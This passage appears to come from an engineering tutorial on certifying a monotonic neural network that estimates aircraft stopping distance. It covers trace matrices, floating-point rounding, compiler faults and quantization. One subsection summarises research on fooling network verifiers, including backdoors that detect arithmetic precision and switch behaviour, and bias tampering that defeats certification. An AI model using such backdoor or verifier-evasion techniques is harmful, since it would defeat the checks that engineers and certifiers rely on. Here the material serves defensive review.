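The network's estimates are exactly right here, so the error comes from R4's floor, which deliberately ignores drag and reverse thrust. To tell whether an error comes from a strict rule or a poor network, engineers have to record both the raw and final estimates and compare them with the true distance. In this case, the comparison would show that the final estimate at a coefficient of 0.1 is outside R5's 10% margin. The engineers could then lower the floor by allowing for drag they can rely on, or accept the longer estimates for the sake of caution.

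For some rules, the rate is uninformative. The code that enlarges boxes changes every output, so engineers should record how much enlargement each box needed in tests. For a language model, they can record how much probability the mask removes. In the friction example, the mask removed 0.6, which strongly suggests that the format lacks a necessary answer.

It is acceptable for the safety claim to depend on a rule if the rule's answers are good enough to use whenever it intervenes, and if the network improves the system in some other way, such as by being more accurate or using less memory. The engineers should set a maximum intervention rate for each important group of situations, such as slippery runways, and keep measuring the actual rate in service. A sudden rise could mean that a sensor has failed, conditions have changed or retraining has made the network worse. If the formula supplies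 most of the answers even when everything is working, the engineers should consider removing the network.

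## Combining the guarantees and writing the trace matrix

R1 to R4 each have a proof, but each proof covers only one piece of the design, and a later piece can undo what an earlier one guaranteed. Engineers therefore have to check every requirement again on the code's final output.

### Combinations that keep the guarantees

A landing x′ counts as harder than x if none of its speed readings is lower, its mass is no lower and its friction is no higher. Under R1, f(x) ≤ f(x′) whenever x′ is harder than x.

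Suppose f satisfies R1 and h is a function of one number that never decreases, such as clipping. Since f(x) ≤ f(x′), h(f(x)) ≤ h(f(x′)), so applying h after f preserves R1.

The larger of two monotonic functions is also monotonic:

max(f(x), g(x)) ≤ max(f(x′), g(x′))

This is true because f(x) ≤ f(x′) and g(x) ≤ g(x′), so neither number on the left can exceed the larger number on the right. R4's rule therefore preserves R1 as long as the floor, v²/(2μg), satisfies R1 too. The floor rises when friction falls or when the median speed v rises. The median cannot fall when the readings rise, because at least two of the three readings are already at or above v and stay there.

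The same argument works for the lowest and highest readings, so sorting the readings before a monotonic network preserves R1 as well. R3 holds because any calculation that uses only the sorted readings gives the same result whatever order the readings were in originally.

Pooling can also satisfy both requirements. If φ and ρ have no negative weights and their activation functions never decrease, raising a reading cannot lower φ's output, the total or the final result. But this restricts what the network can learn. The totals of x, x² and x³ determine the median of three readings if ρ can be any function, but not if ρ must never decrease:

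| Readings | Total of x | Total of x² | Total of x³ | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69.6906, 73.1547, 73.1547 | 216 | 15,560 | 1,121,463 | 73.1547 |
| 70, 72, 74 | 216 | 15,560 | 1,121,472 | 72 |

The third total rises while the median falls, so no monotonic ρ can return the median from these totals. Subtracting a typical speed from each reading helps with rounding, but then the square can fall as a reading rises. With 72 subtracted, it falls from 4 to 1 as a reading rises from 70 to 71. Engineers could instead have φ test each reading against many thresholds, because the median exceeds a threshold exactly when at least two readings do, but sorting is still easier.

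Published theorems about pooling may also use "monotone" in a different sense. *Improving fine-grained expressivity of graph neural networks* (2026) defines a pooled model as monotone if adding elements to the set never lowers the output. A model whose φ rises and then falls can meet that definition and still violate R1.

### Combinations that break them

Suppose the two-brake network must also ensure that pressing the pedals harder never lowers the pressure in either brake. The network itself is monotonic, and a harder press raises its raw output from (3, 2) to (4, 2). The projection layer for y₁ + y₂ ≤ 4 turns these into (2.5, 1.5) and (3, 1), so pressing harder lowers the right brake's pressure from 1.5 to 1.

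Németh and Németh (2012) prove in *Self-dual cones, generalized lattice operations and isotone projections* that projection to the nearest point of a convex set with a non-empty interior is monotonic if and only if no limit that forms part of the set's boundary has two coefficients with the same sign. The coefficients are a₁, a₂, … when the limit is written as a₁y₁ + a₂y₂ + … ≤ b.

To see why, we can scale the coefficients so that their squares add up to 1. Once the raw output is past the limit, raising yᵢ by one unit changes the corrected yⱼ by −aᵢaⱼ, which is negative if the two coefficients have the same sign. For the brakes, both scaled coefficients are about 0.71, so raising the raw left value by one unit lowers the corrected right value by half a unit.

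| Limit | Coefficients | Is the projection monotonic? |
|---|---|---|
| y₁ ≤ 3 | 1, 0 | Yes |
| y₁ ≤ y₂ | 1, −1 | Yes |
| y₁ + y₂ ≤ 4 | 1, 1 | No |
| y₁ + y₂ ≤ 2y₃ | 1, 1, −2 | No |

A limit that links three or more outputs always fails, because at least two of its coefficients must have the same sign. For the brakes, engineers could clip each pressure to 2, which is monotonic but rules out (3, 1). They could also require only that the total pressure never fall, which the projection satisfies.

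Switching to a fallback can break R1 even if the network and the fallback are both monotonic. Suppose the software uses a conservative braking table whenever the raw estimate is below R4's floor. With μ at 0.3, two landings might give:

| Touchdown speed | R4's floor | Raw estimate | Braking table | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 m/s | 832 m | 830 m | 1,000 m | 1,000 m |
| 71 m/s | 856 m | 860 m | 1,030 m | 860 m |

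The faster landing passes the check, so the software uses the network's shorter answer, and the estimate falls by 140 m.

A switch is safe if two conditions hold: the fallback's answer is never below the network's wherever the software uses it, and every landing harder than one that triggers the fallback triggers it too. The only switch that can then happen as landings get harder is from network to fallback, and

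network(x) ≤ network(x′) ≤ fallback(x′)

Switching at a fixed median speed meets the second condition, but switching when the raw estimate is below the floor does not. Taking the larger of the raw estimate and the floor avoids the problem.

Computing R4's floor from s₁ instead of the median, as a programming shortcut, can break R3. Suppose μ is 0.3 and the raw estimate is 850 m. Readings of 70, 72 and 74 m/s give a floor of 832 m, so the final estimate stays at 850 m. Reversing the order of the readings raises both the floor and the final estimate to 930 m. The first result also violates R4, because the floor for the median speed is 881 m. R1 still holds, so testing R1 would not reveal the mistake.

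### When no number satisfies both R2 and R4

Suppose the permitted inputs include touchdown speeds up to 90 m/s and friction coefficients down to 0.05. At those two extremes, R4's floor is

90² / (2 × 0.05 × 9.81) ≈ 8,257 m

R2 allows at most 4,000 m, so no number satisfies both. The floor is monotonic, so it is highest at the hardest permitted landing, and checking that one case is enough to find the conflict. The conflict affects every landing where v² is greater than 78,480μ, which at a coefficient of 0.05 means speeds above about 63 m/s.

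Such coefficients do occur. The FAA's *Landing Performance Data for Time-of-Arrival Landing Performance Assessments* (2015) gives 0.08 for ice and 0.05 for high speeds on water or slush more than 3 mm deep.

A set of requirements is unrealisable if no implementation can satisfy all of them together. Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), in *Plenty to FRET About*, used a NASA tool to search for such conflicts among the requirements for a robot that helps people get dressed. One requirement was that the robot must immediately confirm any ambiguous or risky command. Another was that it must use several means of communication before confirming an incomplete spoken command. The two can conflict when a command is both ambiguous and incomplete. Many of the other problems came from missing assumptions about the robot's starting state.

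A more sophisticated output layer would not help with R2 and R4. *CAffNet* (2026), for example, presents a layer for limits that vary with the input, but its proof assumes that every input has at least one permitted output.

A programmer could hide the conflict by choosing the order of `min` and `max`, which would give one requirement priority. DO-178C rules this out. According to QRA Corp's *Aerospace Requirements Guide and Checklist*, the standard says that developers should report inadequate or incorrect inputs to the process that produced them. The stopping-distance engineers therefore have to take the conflict back to the people who wrote R2 and R4.

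That discussion may show that one requirement is too crude. The FAA's coefficient of 0.05 applies only from 85% of the hydroplaning speed upwards (the speed at which tyres begin to ride on a film of water). Below that, the coefficient can be as high as 0.16. For a tyre pressure of 200 pounds per square inch, the FAA's formula puts the change at about 56 m/s. If the coefficient is 0.16 below that speed, the floor becomes:

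| Touchdown speed | Floor with 0.05 throughout | Floor with 0.05, then 0.16 |
|---|---|---|
| 70 m/s | 4,995 m | about 2,820 m |
| 90 m/s | 8,257 m | about 6,090 m |

The more realistic floor removes the conflict at 70 m/s but not at 90 m/s. Leaving drag and reverse thrust out of R4 is also open to discussion. The FAA recommends leaving out the drag from slush and water because they are often shallower than reported. But it allows credit for reverse thrust under certain conditions, including that the reversers fail no more than about once in 10,000 landings.

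Some landings will still have no acceptable answer. The FAA's table gives no coefficient at all for its most slippery category, because aircraft should not operate on such runways. The software needs a similar output:

> R6: The software shall report "no valid estimate" instead of a distance if R4's floor or the network's raw output exceeds 4,000 m, or if any input or the raw output is invalid.

Because R6 includes the raw output, the software rejects a raw estimate of 5,200 m instead of clipping it to 4,000 m. Clipping could have prevented a warning.

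*Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) uses an output of this kind. Two different networks read each airport sign, and a monitor marks the result as invalid if they disagree about the sign or their bounding boxes overlap too little. The researchers chose the overlap threshold to keep the system available more than 95% of the time. R6 likewise needs a limit on how often the software may refuse to give an estimate.

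### What the new requirement changes

Chakraborty and colleagues warn that resolving one conflict can create others, so engineers have to check the whole set again. R6 affects every other requirement except R4:

- **R1 and R2** can now apply only to valid estimates. The floor and the raw output are both monotonic, so if either is too high for one landing, it is too high for every harder one. A harder landing with valid inputs therefore never gets an estimate when an easier one was refused for this reason.
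- **R3** must cover refusals as well as distances. The software has to apply the same permitted range to all three speed readings, or their order could determine whether it gives an estimate.
- **R5** must state how to count refused landings. If testers leave them out, the software could score better by refusing the difficult ones. Counting each refusal as an error prevents this.

The crew warning has to change too. Its code checks whether the stopping distance is greater than the remaining runway. If programmers represented "no valid estimate" as −1 or "not a number", that comparison would be false and the crew would get no warning. The function therefore needs a separate validity flag:

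```
/* [LLR-12.1] */
bool overrun_warning(bool valid, float stop_dist_m, float runway_left_m) {
    return !valid || stop_dist_m > runway_left_m;
}
```

R6 is what DO-178C calls a derived requirement, because it came from the software developers rather than from the wider system's requirements. According to an FAA report on the reasoning behind the standard, developers must give such requirements to the people who assess the whole system's safety. Those assessors may decide, for instance, that a failed sensor and a runway that is too slippery should produce different messages.

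### The completed design

The whole component now fits in a few lines:

```
def stopping_distance(s1, s2, s3, m, mu):
    if not permitted(s1, s2, s3, m, mu):       # [R6]
        return NO_ESTIMATE
    low, v, high = sort(s1, s2, s3)            # [R3]
    floor = v * v / (2 * mu * 9.81)            # [R4]
    raw   = network([low, v, high, m, -mu])    # [R1] [R5]
    if not is_finite(raw):                     # [R6]
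        return NO_ESTIMATE
    if floor > 4000 or raw > 4000:             # [R2] [R6]
        return NO_ESTIMATE
    estimate = max(raw, floor, 300)            # [R2] [R4]
    log(raw, estimate)
    return estimate
```

`NO_ESTIMATE` sets the validity flag to false. The network has no negative weights, and its activation functions never decrease.

Every distance this code returns satisfies R1 to R4. It is at least 300 m and at least the floor, because it is the largest of the raw output, the floor and 300 m. It is at most 4,000 m, because none of those three exceeds 4,000 m. It is monotonic because the raw output and the floor are monotonic and 300 is constant. The order of the readings makes no difference, because every line after the sort uses only the sorted values.

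### The trace matrix

A trace matrix is a table that links each requirement to its design element and its verification evidence. *SWE-052*, a page in NASA's software engineering handbook, advises engineers to list each requirement only once, preferably with its text, and to fill in the table from left to right as the project advances. Reading from right to left then gives the backward trace.

For a network with guarantees by construction, the trace matrix needs three columns beyond the usual ones. The first gives the argument that the code satisfies the requirement, because a link only shows where the code is. The second lists the assumptions behind that argument, and the third lists what engineers have to recheck when the weights change.

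| Requirement | Design element | Why it suffices | Assumptions | Verification evidence | Recheck after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1: A harder landing never gets a shorter estimate | No negative weights; −μ as an input; sort, floor and maximum | No step can lower the result as landings get harder | Speeds and μ are positive; no other route leads from the inputs to the output | Search of the weight file; review of the inputs and activation functions; tests on pairs of landings | Signs of all the new weights |
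| R2: Valid estimates lie between 300 and 4,000 m | Maximum with 300; refusal above 4,000 | One number in the maximum is 300 and none exceeds 4,000 | R6's checks run before the maximum | Review; tests on both sides of each limit | That the fixed code is unchanged |
| R3: The order of the speed readings makes no difference | Sort | Later lines use only the sorted readings | The sensors are interchangeable and have the same permitted range | Tests of all six orders; search for later uses of s₁, s₂ and s₃ | That the fixed code is unchanged |
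| R4: The estimate is never below v²/(2μg) | Floor and maximum | The maximum includes the floor | The median speed and μ are correct; no later line lowers the result | Tests with raw values above and below the floor | That the fixed code is unchanged; how often the floor replaces the network's answer |
| R5: 95% of test landings are within 10% of the true distance | None; links to the dataset, architecture and training settings | No proof; statistics support it | Test landings resemble landings in service | Errors of the final estimates, for each runway surface | All accuracy tests |
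| R6: The software reports "no valid estimate" in the stated cases | The three checks that return `NO_ESTIMATE` | Each stated case has a check | The crew warning treats a refusal as a reason to warn | Tests that trigger each check | Share of landings refused |

The assumptions column shows how the rows depend on one another. If a later engineer removed the check for values above 4,000 m to give crews more estimates, R2 would fail even though the line that computes the estimate had not changed. The engineer can find this dependency in R2's row before removing the check.

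R5's row should say plainly that no line of code guarantees it. Testers have to measure the final estimates, not the raw ones.

R5's row can also link to a second matrix for the data. Dmitriev and colleagues tagged each image with the data requirements it served, and a tool listed the files for each requirement. Their table listed 228 images for fair weather but only 48 for snow. A similar table for landings would show whether the dataset has enough landings on slippery runways to support R5 in those conditions.

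### Tracing backwards

The engineers then check which requirement each design element serves. NASA calls an element that serves no requirement an "orphan". Either the element is unnecessary, or the engineers need it and add the missing requirement.

The line that logs the raw and final estimates has no tag, but the team needs this line to measure the intervention rate. The engineers should therefore add a requirement to record both estimates, as well as refusals, which the line does not currently log.

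The lowest and highest speed readings are harder to justify. R4 needs only the median, and a network that received only the median would also satisfy R1 and R3. The extra readings can also do harm. If one faulty sensor reports 85 m/s while the other two report 70, the median is still 70, but the network also receives the 85 and may give a longer estimate. Only R5 could justify keeping these two inputs, so the engineers should train a network without them, which would have 1,217 weights instead of 1,281. If that network passes the accuracy tests, they should remove the extra inputs.

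The backward trace stops at the weight file. The file as a whole helps meet R5, and the signs of the weights help meet R1.

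## Checking that the deployed code keeps the guarantee

The trace matrix links each requirement to source code and a weight file, but the aircraft runs a translated version of both. Engineers usually train a network with a Python library, export it to a file that lists its operations and weights, and compile that file for the aircraft's computer. Exporting or compiling the network can change the calculation. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the European aviation regulator EASA expects developers to document every such transformation and show that it does not degrade the network's behaviour.

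*Analysis of Failures and Risks in Deep Learning Model Converters* (2023) examines 200 failures in tools that export networks to ONNX, a widely used file format. In 56% of cases the tool crashed, which a user would notice, but in 33% it produced a wrong model. In *Optimization-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) found 56 previously unknown bugs during two weeks of testing TVM and ONNX Runtime, two compilers that optimise exported networks. The compilers' developers confirmed 42 of them.

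### From the training code to the installed program

If engineers export R1's network without first replacing the unrestricted numbers with their absolute values, a check for negative numbers will reject a correct network. Worse, if a compiler fault removed the absolute-value operation, the network would actually use negative weights.

Compilers also merge neighbouring operations. A compiler might replace (−μ) × 0.5 with μ × (−0.5), which puts a correct negative weight in the first layer. The reviewer therefore has to check each weight's sign together with any sign change or scaling next to it. A more dangerous mistake is to reverse the sign of μ twice, once in the aircraft's input code and once in the exported network. Every weight would pass the search, but the estimate would rise as the runway became less slippery.

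Some networks contain batch normalization, which rescales each unit's sum with numbers learned in training:

output = γ × (sum − mean) / spread + β

Exporters often fold this step into the weights before it. If the spread is 2 and γ is −0.8, a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.5 × (−0.8) / 2 = −0.2, so the sign check has to run on the merged weights. Layer normalization is unsuitable for a monotonic network because it subtracts the average of a layer's current values, so raising one value can lower the others.

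In the straight-line design, the line is a skip connection, which carries values past one or more layers. The reviewer should confirm that the line is still there, covers every monotonic input and has a slope at least equal to the limit on g. If the code rescales the weights just before each calculation, the exporter must save the rescaled weights. Nolte and colleagues describe a version in which training corrects the stored weights after every step, so those weights can be exported unchanged.

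Input scaling is often done outside the exported file. Subtracting a mean and dividing by a positive number preserves order, but the constants have to match the weights. Retraining on new landings usually changes both, so engineers should store the constants and weights together.

Compilation can remove limits. In 2025, users reported that some versions of TensorRT, NVIDIA's compiler, ignored a clip operation's upper limit when its lower limit was 0 and the operation came directly after a layer's weighted sum. A stopping-distance network that clips its output to between 0 and 1 and later converts it to metres could lose its upper limit this way.

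Searching the exported file for a clip can also mislead. Artoriuz reports in *TF/Keras clip gets converted to ONNX min->max instead of clip* that TensorFlow's clip becomes a minimum followed by a maximum, so the search can miss it. A clip that the search does find may lack a practical limit, because ONNX's *Clip* definition sets a missing limit to the lowest or highest number the format can represent.

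The same definition returns the upper limit for every input when the lower limit is above it, as happens when R4's floor exceeds 4,000 m. The graphics-processor version in ONNX Runtime did not follow this rule until ONNX Runtime's *[CUDA] Fix clip operator* corrected it. Engineers can avoid all these faults by exporting only the network and keeping R2, R3, R4 and R6 in ordinary code outside it, as the completed design does.

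### Rounding and non-negative weights

The proofs for R1 and R3 use real numbers, which can have any number of digits. A 32-bit floating-point number holds only 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones, so the computer rounds almost every result. IEEE 754, the standard that most processors follow, requires each addition, multiplication and division to return the representable number nearest to the exact result. We call this rounding step fl.

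Rounding to the nearest representable number cannot reverse the order of two numbers. Let fl(x) be the rounded value of x, and suppose a ≤ b but fl(a) > fl(b). Then a is at or above the midpoint between fl(b) and fl(a), and b is at or below it. Since a ≤ b, both must equal the midpoint, but a fixed rule for ties would then round them to the same number, which contradicts fl(a) > fl(b).

Mikaitis (2023), in *Monotonicity of Multi-Term Floating-Point Adders*, uses this fact to prove that computed weighted sums preserve order. For a weight w that is not negative, an input x ≤ x′ and partial sums s ≤ s′:

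fl(wx) ≤ fl(wx′)

fl(s + fl(wx)) ≤ fl(s′ + fl(wx′))

Repeating the second step for each term covers the whole sum. ReLU only compares a number with zero, so it adds no rounding. A network with no negative weights therefore satisfies R1 exactly on a real computer. Rounding may keep the estimate level where it should rise slightly, but cannot make it fall.

R4's code preserves order for the same reason. Its floor can still be too low, by less than a millimetre for distances up to 4,000 m, so R4, unlike R1, needs a small tolerance.

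The proof requires that the activation code's output never decrease as its input increases. A sigmoid may fail this condition because mathematical libraries approximate it with several formulas, and the output can dip slightly where one formula takes over from another. There are only about 4.3 billion 32-bit numbers, so engineers can run the activation code on every one in increasing order and confirm that the output never decreases.

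### When the order of addition changes

The proof also requires the program to add the terms in the same order for every landing. Near 10⁸, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 8 apart, so adding 1 has no effect:

(10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ = 0

(10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 = 1

If the order of addition varied between runs, an input of 1 could give an output of 1 while an input of 2 gave 0. An ordinary loop always adds in the same order, but a library may change the order with the batch size or number of threads.

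These two sums also show how rounding breaks R3. If a pooled network's three readings contribute 10⁸, 1 and −10⁸ to a total, the total is 0 or 1 depending on the order of the readings. Real differences would normally be tiny, but R3 requires equality, and even a tiny difference can determine whether the crew gets a warning. Sorting the readings first, as the completed design does, solves the problem. For a network that averages over transformed inputs, the code can sort the results before adding them.

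Graphics processors need more care because some programs add partial results in whatever order the parallel calculations finish. The 2026 paper *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* identified this as the only genuine source of run-to-run differences in its experiments, and found it only in certain programs that convert integers back to ordinary numbers.

NVIDIA's processors also contain tensor cores, circuits that multiply and add several pairs of numbers at once. Mikaitis used one on an A100 processor to add eight products, each 1 × 1, to a starting value:

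| Starting value | Exact total | Computed total |
|---|---|---|
| 33,554,430 | 33,554,438 | 33,554,436 |
| 33,554,432 | 33,554,440 | 33,554,432 |

Raising the starting value by 2 lowered the total by 4, even though every weight was positive. The circuit aligns all the numbers with the largest one and discards any digits that no longer fit. The larger starting value is 2²⁵, and the spacing between representable numbers doubles at each power of two, so the circuit discarded the 1s being added. Mikaitis proves that adders of this kind can fail this way when adding as few as four numbers.

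At a distance of 2,500 m, an error of this relative size would be about 0.3 mm. Rounding the estimate to whole metres would not remove it, because a small decrease in the estimate that crossed a rounding boundary would become a decrease of 1 m.

Engineers may be using tensor cores without knowing it. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains that matrix multiplications labelled as 32-bit typically run on tensor cores in a shorter format, TF32, unless somebody turns it off. Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, found that tensor core arithmetic also differs between generations, so a proof for one processor may not apply to its replacement. A network with 1,281 weights is small enough to run without tensor cores, using the processor's ordinary multiply-and-add instructions, which do follow IEEE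 754.

### The straight-line design loses its exact guarantee

In the straight-line design, g may fall as an input rises, and the added line makes up for it. Rounding affects the two parts separately, so they may no longer cancel. Take a computer that keeps three significant digits, with λ = 1 and

g(x) = (100 − x) − 99

f(x) = g(x) + x

In exact arithmetic, f(x) is 1 for every x. The computer gets something else:

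| x | 100 − x, rounded | g(x) | f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 100 | 1 | 1.04 |
| 0.06 | 99.9 | 0.9 | 0.96 |

The input rose and the output fell. With non-negative weights this cannot happen, because no single step ever falls when an input rises.

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) explains that a network run in floating-point arithmetic has no Lipschitz constant, because rounding can change its output by a fixed amount no matter how close two inputs are. Using a larger constant in the bound helps with large changes in an input but not with the smallest ones.

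Engineers can still prove a weaker property. If the computed output is never more than E from the exact one, then for any harder landing x′

computed f(x) ≤ computed f(x′) + 2E

Murray shows how to calculate such a bound for networks whose activation functions act on one value at a time. Nolte and colleagues' design uses GroupSort, which acts on several values at once, so the theory would need extending before engineers could apply it to that design.

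### Invalid numbers

Any comparison with "not a number" (NaN) is false, so the effect of a clip depends on how the programmer wrote it:

| Code | Result when x is NaN |
|---|---|
| `if (x > 4000) x = 4000; if (x < 300) x = 300;` | NaN |
| `x = x < 4000 ? x : 4000; x = x > 300 ? x : 300;` | 4,000 |
| `x = x > 300 ? x : 300; x = x < 4000 ? x : 4000;` | 300 |

All three give the same results for ordinary numbers. The last is the most dangerous because it turns a failed calculation into the shortest permitted stopping distance. Results can also depend on the processor. In ONNX Runtime, the minimum and maximum operations returned NaN on CPUs but not on GPUs until *Recognize NaN operands in Min and Max ops* changed them.

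The completed design checks that the raw output is finite, but an invalid number inside the network may not reach that check. If the code for ReLU is `x > 0 ? x : 0`, a NaN becomes 0 and the output looks normal. cchung100m (2026), in *[Relax][ONNX] Preserve NaN in Relu to align with ONNX Runtime*, changed the TVM compiler to keep the NaN. A project member objected that the extra step would slow programs down to handle a rare case, and preferred to leave the behaviour undefined. Engineers should therefore not rely on a compiler to preserve NaN.

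The code should reject invalid inputs before they reach the network. It should accept x only if `x >= low && x <= high`, because a check that rejects x if `x < low || x > high` lets NaN through. The check must also come before the sort, because a sorting routine may leave the readings in the wrong order if one of them is NaN. With "fast" mathematics options on, the compiler can assume that NaN never occurs and remove the checks, so the reviewer should confirm that these options are off.

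Valid inputs can still produce NaN if a sum overflows to infinity and a later step subtracts infinity from it. For a network with no negative weights, running the code on the easiest and hardest permitted landings can rule this out. Every partial sum is lowest for the easiest landing and highest for the hardest, so if all of them are finite in both runs, they are finite for every landing in between.

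### Attacks on verified networks

Researchers have also used rounding errors to fool verifiers. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard searched for inputs that disproved a verifier's claims about a trained network. They also constructed networks that made another verifier give wrong results. In 2021, Zombori and colleagues hid a backdoor in a network by exploiting numerical errors in the verifier's solver.

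Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, attacked the gap between the network a verifier analyses and the one that runs. They added a unit that calculates

2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴

The result is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic, so the unit can detect the precision and switch the network's behaviour. One such network classified handwritten digits with 98.11% accuracy in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. Other versions detected the order of addition. All eight verifiers tested missed the precision backdoor and the hardest of the order backdoors.

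Szász and colleagues also proved that a standard method that calculates a range for every sum is reliable for the installed network if it uses the same precision, rounding and fixed order of addition as the network. They add that verifiers will probably need strong assumptions like these, because covering every possible order would take too much computation.

In 2026, Murray attacked a network differently, by adding 1,000,000 to each bias in its last hidden layer and cancelling the addition in the next layer. Accuracy hardly changed, but the large numbers magnified the rounding errors. A formally verified program certified that small changes to 9,549 test images could not alter the network's answers, but Murray found counterexamples for 24 of those images. Without the tampering, the same search found none. A reviewer should therefore look for unusually large weights and biases that almost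 cancel.

A network with no negative weights can still contain a precision detector, because the subtraction can be in a bias. Each computer's estimates would satisfy R1 despite the detector, provided the computer follows IEEE 754 and adds in a fixed order. But the detector could make the estimates differ between two computers and ruin their accuracy on one, so the engineers have to measure R5 on the aircraft's own computer.

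### Quantization

Quantization replaces a network's weights, and often its intermediate values, with small integers to save memory and time. An integer q represents

value = scale × (q − zero point)

where the scale is positive. With 8 bits, q has only 256 possible values. The effect on a guarantee depends on the construction.

**Non-negative weights.** Rounding a non-negative weight to the nearest permitted value cannot make it negative if zero is one of those values. The reviewer has to check the sign of q − zero point, since q itself may be negative. The sums must not overflow, because an integer that exceeds its maximum can wrap round to a large negative number. With a zero point of 0, a sum of 32 products of 8-bit integers is at most 524,288, which fits in 32 bits but not in 16, where the maximum is 32,767.

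The scale must also be the same for every landing. In dynamic quantization, the program chooses the scale from the current input, which can break R1. Suppose it divides the largest input into ten steps, and the output is 0.1a + b:

| a | b | Scale | b after rounding | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.6 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 11 | 4.6 | 1.1 | 4.4 | 5.5 |

Both weights are positive, but the output falls as a rises, because the larger scale rounds b down.

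When a network adds a straight line to a function g with a limited slope, rounding can push g's weights over their limit. Weights of 0.36, 0.36 and 0.28 add up to 1, but rounded to the nearest 0.1 they become 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3, which add up to 1.1. Engineers can round the weights towards zero instead, or recalculate the limit and make the line steeper. Neither solves the larger problem that g now moves in steps. A tiny rise in speed can lower g by a whole step while the line barely rises, so R1 holds only within a tolerance.

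Sorting still preserves order invariance, provided all three readings have the same scale until the sort. Pooling can preserve it better than before, because integer addition gives the same total in any order unless it overflows.

**Limits and fixed rules.** An 8-bit output with steps of 16 m can be 4,000 m but not 300 m. The nearest values are 288 m and 304 m, and 288 m violates R2. R4's floor and the projection layer for the brake pressures have the same problem, so engineers should convert the raw output back to an ordinary number before these steps.

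Rane (2026) warns in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* that the LiteRT converter returns 8-bit integers that the calling program must convert. If the stopping-distance software skipped this step, every raw value would lie between −128 and 127. The last line would then return R4's floor or 300 m on every landing, and all the results would satisfy R1 to R4. Only the accuracy tests and an intervention rate of 100% would reveal the fault.

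Rane also measured how often conversion changes a network's answers, using four image classifiers and one text classifier. All 34 converted networks that kept strict 32-bit arithmetic gave the same answers as the originals on every test input. With TensorRT's default setting, which allows TF32, one image classifier's answer changed on 9 of 7,854 images.

Quantized versions changed far more. For the image classifier ResNet50, one 8-bit version gave a different answer for 4.07% of images, while its accuracy fell by only 0.15 percentage points. It corrected 102 of the original's errors and introduced 114 new ones. Engineers choose the scales by running a sample of inputs through the network, and two versions made from different samples disagreed on 3.44% of images. Engineers therefore have to compare individual answers as well as average accuracy, and repeat the comparison whenever they choose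 new scales.

### A review procedure

A review can start with someone reading the fixed code, the list of operations in the exported file and the compiler settings. A short program should then check that every effective weight in the final network has the right sign, that every weight is finite, that the activation functions are on an approved list and that no route from the readings bypasses the sort.

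Property-based tests check a general rule on many random inputs, so testers do not need to know the correct answer for each one. They should run the complete program on the aircraft's computer:

```
for trial in range(1_000_000):
    x = random_landing()
    y = make_harder(x)                     # sometimes by the smallest possible step
    assert distance(x) <= distance(y)      # [R1] a refusal counts as infinity
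    for p in reorderings(x):
        assert distance(p) == distance(x)  # [R3]
```

If a million random pairs pass, the engineers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in a million pairs drawn the same way would fail. This does not rule out a fault that needs an unusual combination of inputs. *The Output-Space Hypothesis* (2026) describes a simple bug in a GPU program that is hard to expose with such comparisons, because it appears only when the inputs are related in a complicated way. The tests should therefore include the smallest possible changes, values near powers of two, the limits of each range, and invalid numbers.

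Engineers should also compare the installed network with the original on a fixed set of inputs. Rane chose the 200 inputs on which the original image classifier was least certain. These inputs revealed at least one changed answer in all 40 versions of the classifier that altered 0.5% or more of the main test answers, while 200 random inputs revealed a change in 95% of those versions. For the stopping distance, the equivalent inputs would be landings where the estimate is close to the remaining runway or to 4,000 m.

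A proof covers inputs that no test reaches, but only if its assumptions about the program hold. Murray's theorems, for example, have computer-checked proofs, but the program that applies them is separate and unverified. Engineers can test the checks by adding faults to a copy of the software. They might make one weight negative, remove the sort or swap the arguments of a comparison, and confirm that at least one check fails each time.

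| Check | What it can miss | After retraining | After a change of compiler or hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Changes that the compiler or a library makes later | Confirm that only the weights and scaling constants changed | Repeat for the settings and the new compiled version |
| Automatic structural check | Rounding; a wrong direction in the check itself | Repeat | Repeat on the new compiled version |
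| Runs on the easiest and hardest landings | Invalid numbers from inputs outside the permitted range | Repeat | Repeat |
| Activation code on every 32-bit number | Faults elsewhere in the program | Not needed if the code is unchanged | Repeat |
| Property-based tests | Rare combinations of inputs | Repeat | Repeat |
| Comparison with the original network | Faults that both versions share | Repeat with new reference answers | Repeat with the existing answers |
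| Proof | False assumptions about rounding, order of addition or the code | Still valid if the structural check passes | Confirm every assumption again |

Accuracy tests for R5 also belong in the last two columns. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that under EASA's guidance, a change to the hardware or development environment requires an analysis of which assurance objectives developers must reassess, and earlier certification does not carry over automatically.

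## Presenting the guarantee to a certifier

The engineers should give the certifier a safety argument that explains how the evidence supports a stated claim about the software's safety. Without one, the certifier has to work out from the trace matrix and test results why the software is safe. NASA (2024), in slides on machine-learning components, recommends stating each claim explicitly, along with its level of assurance. The claim must follow from the component's properties together with assumptions about its surroundings.

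### The argument for R1

For the stopping-distance software, the claim compares any two permitted landings. The installed program never gives the harder one a shorter distance, and if it refuses the easier one, it refuses the harder one too. Four statements support this:

| Statement | Evidence |
|---|---|
| No step in the design can lower the result as a landing gets harder | The proof; a review of the sort, the floor, the maximum and the refusal checks |
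| The installed network has no negative weights and uses only approved activation functions | The structural check on the compiled network; a checksum (a short code computed from a file's contents) that matches the file on the aircraft |
| Rounding cannot reverse the order of two results | The compiler settings; the processor's documentation; the run of the activation code on every 32-bit number |
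| No permitted landing produces an invalid number | The runs on the easiest and hardest landings |

If all four statements are true, so is the claim. The argument does not depend on the million random pairs from the property-based tests, but engineers should still include them because a single failed pair would prove that at least one statement is false.

The claim is about the numbers that the program receives, but the crew cares about the runway. Getting from one to the other takes an assumption:

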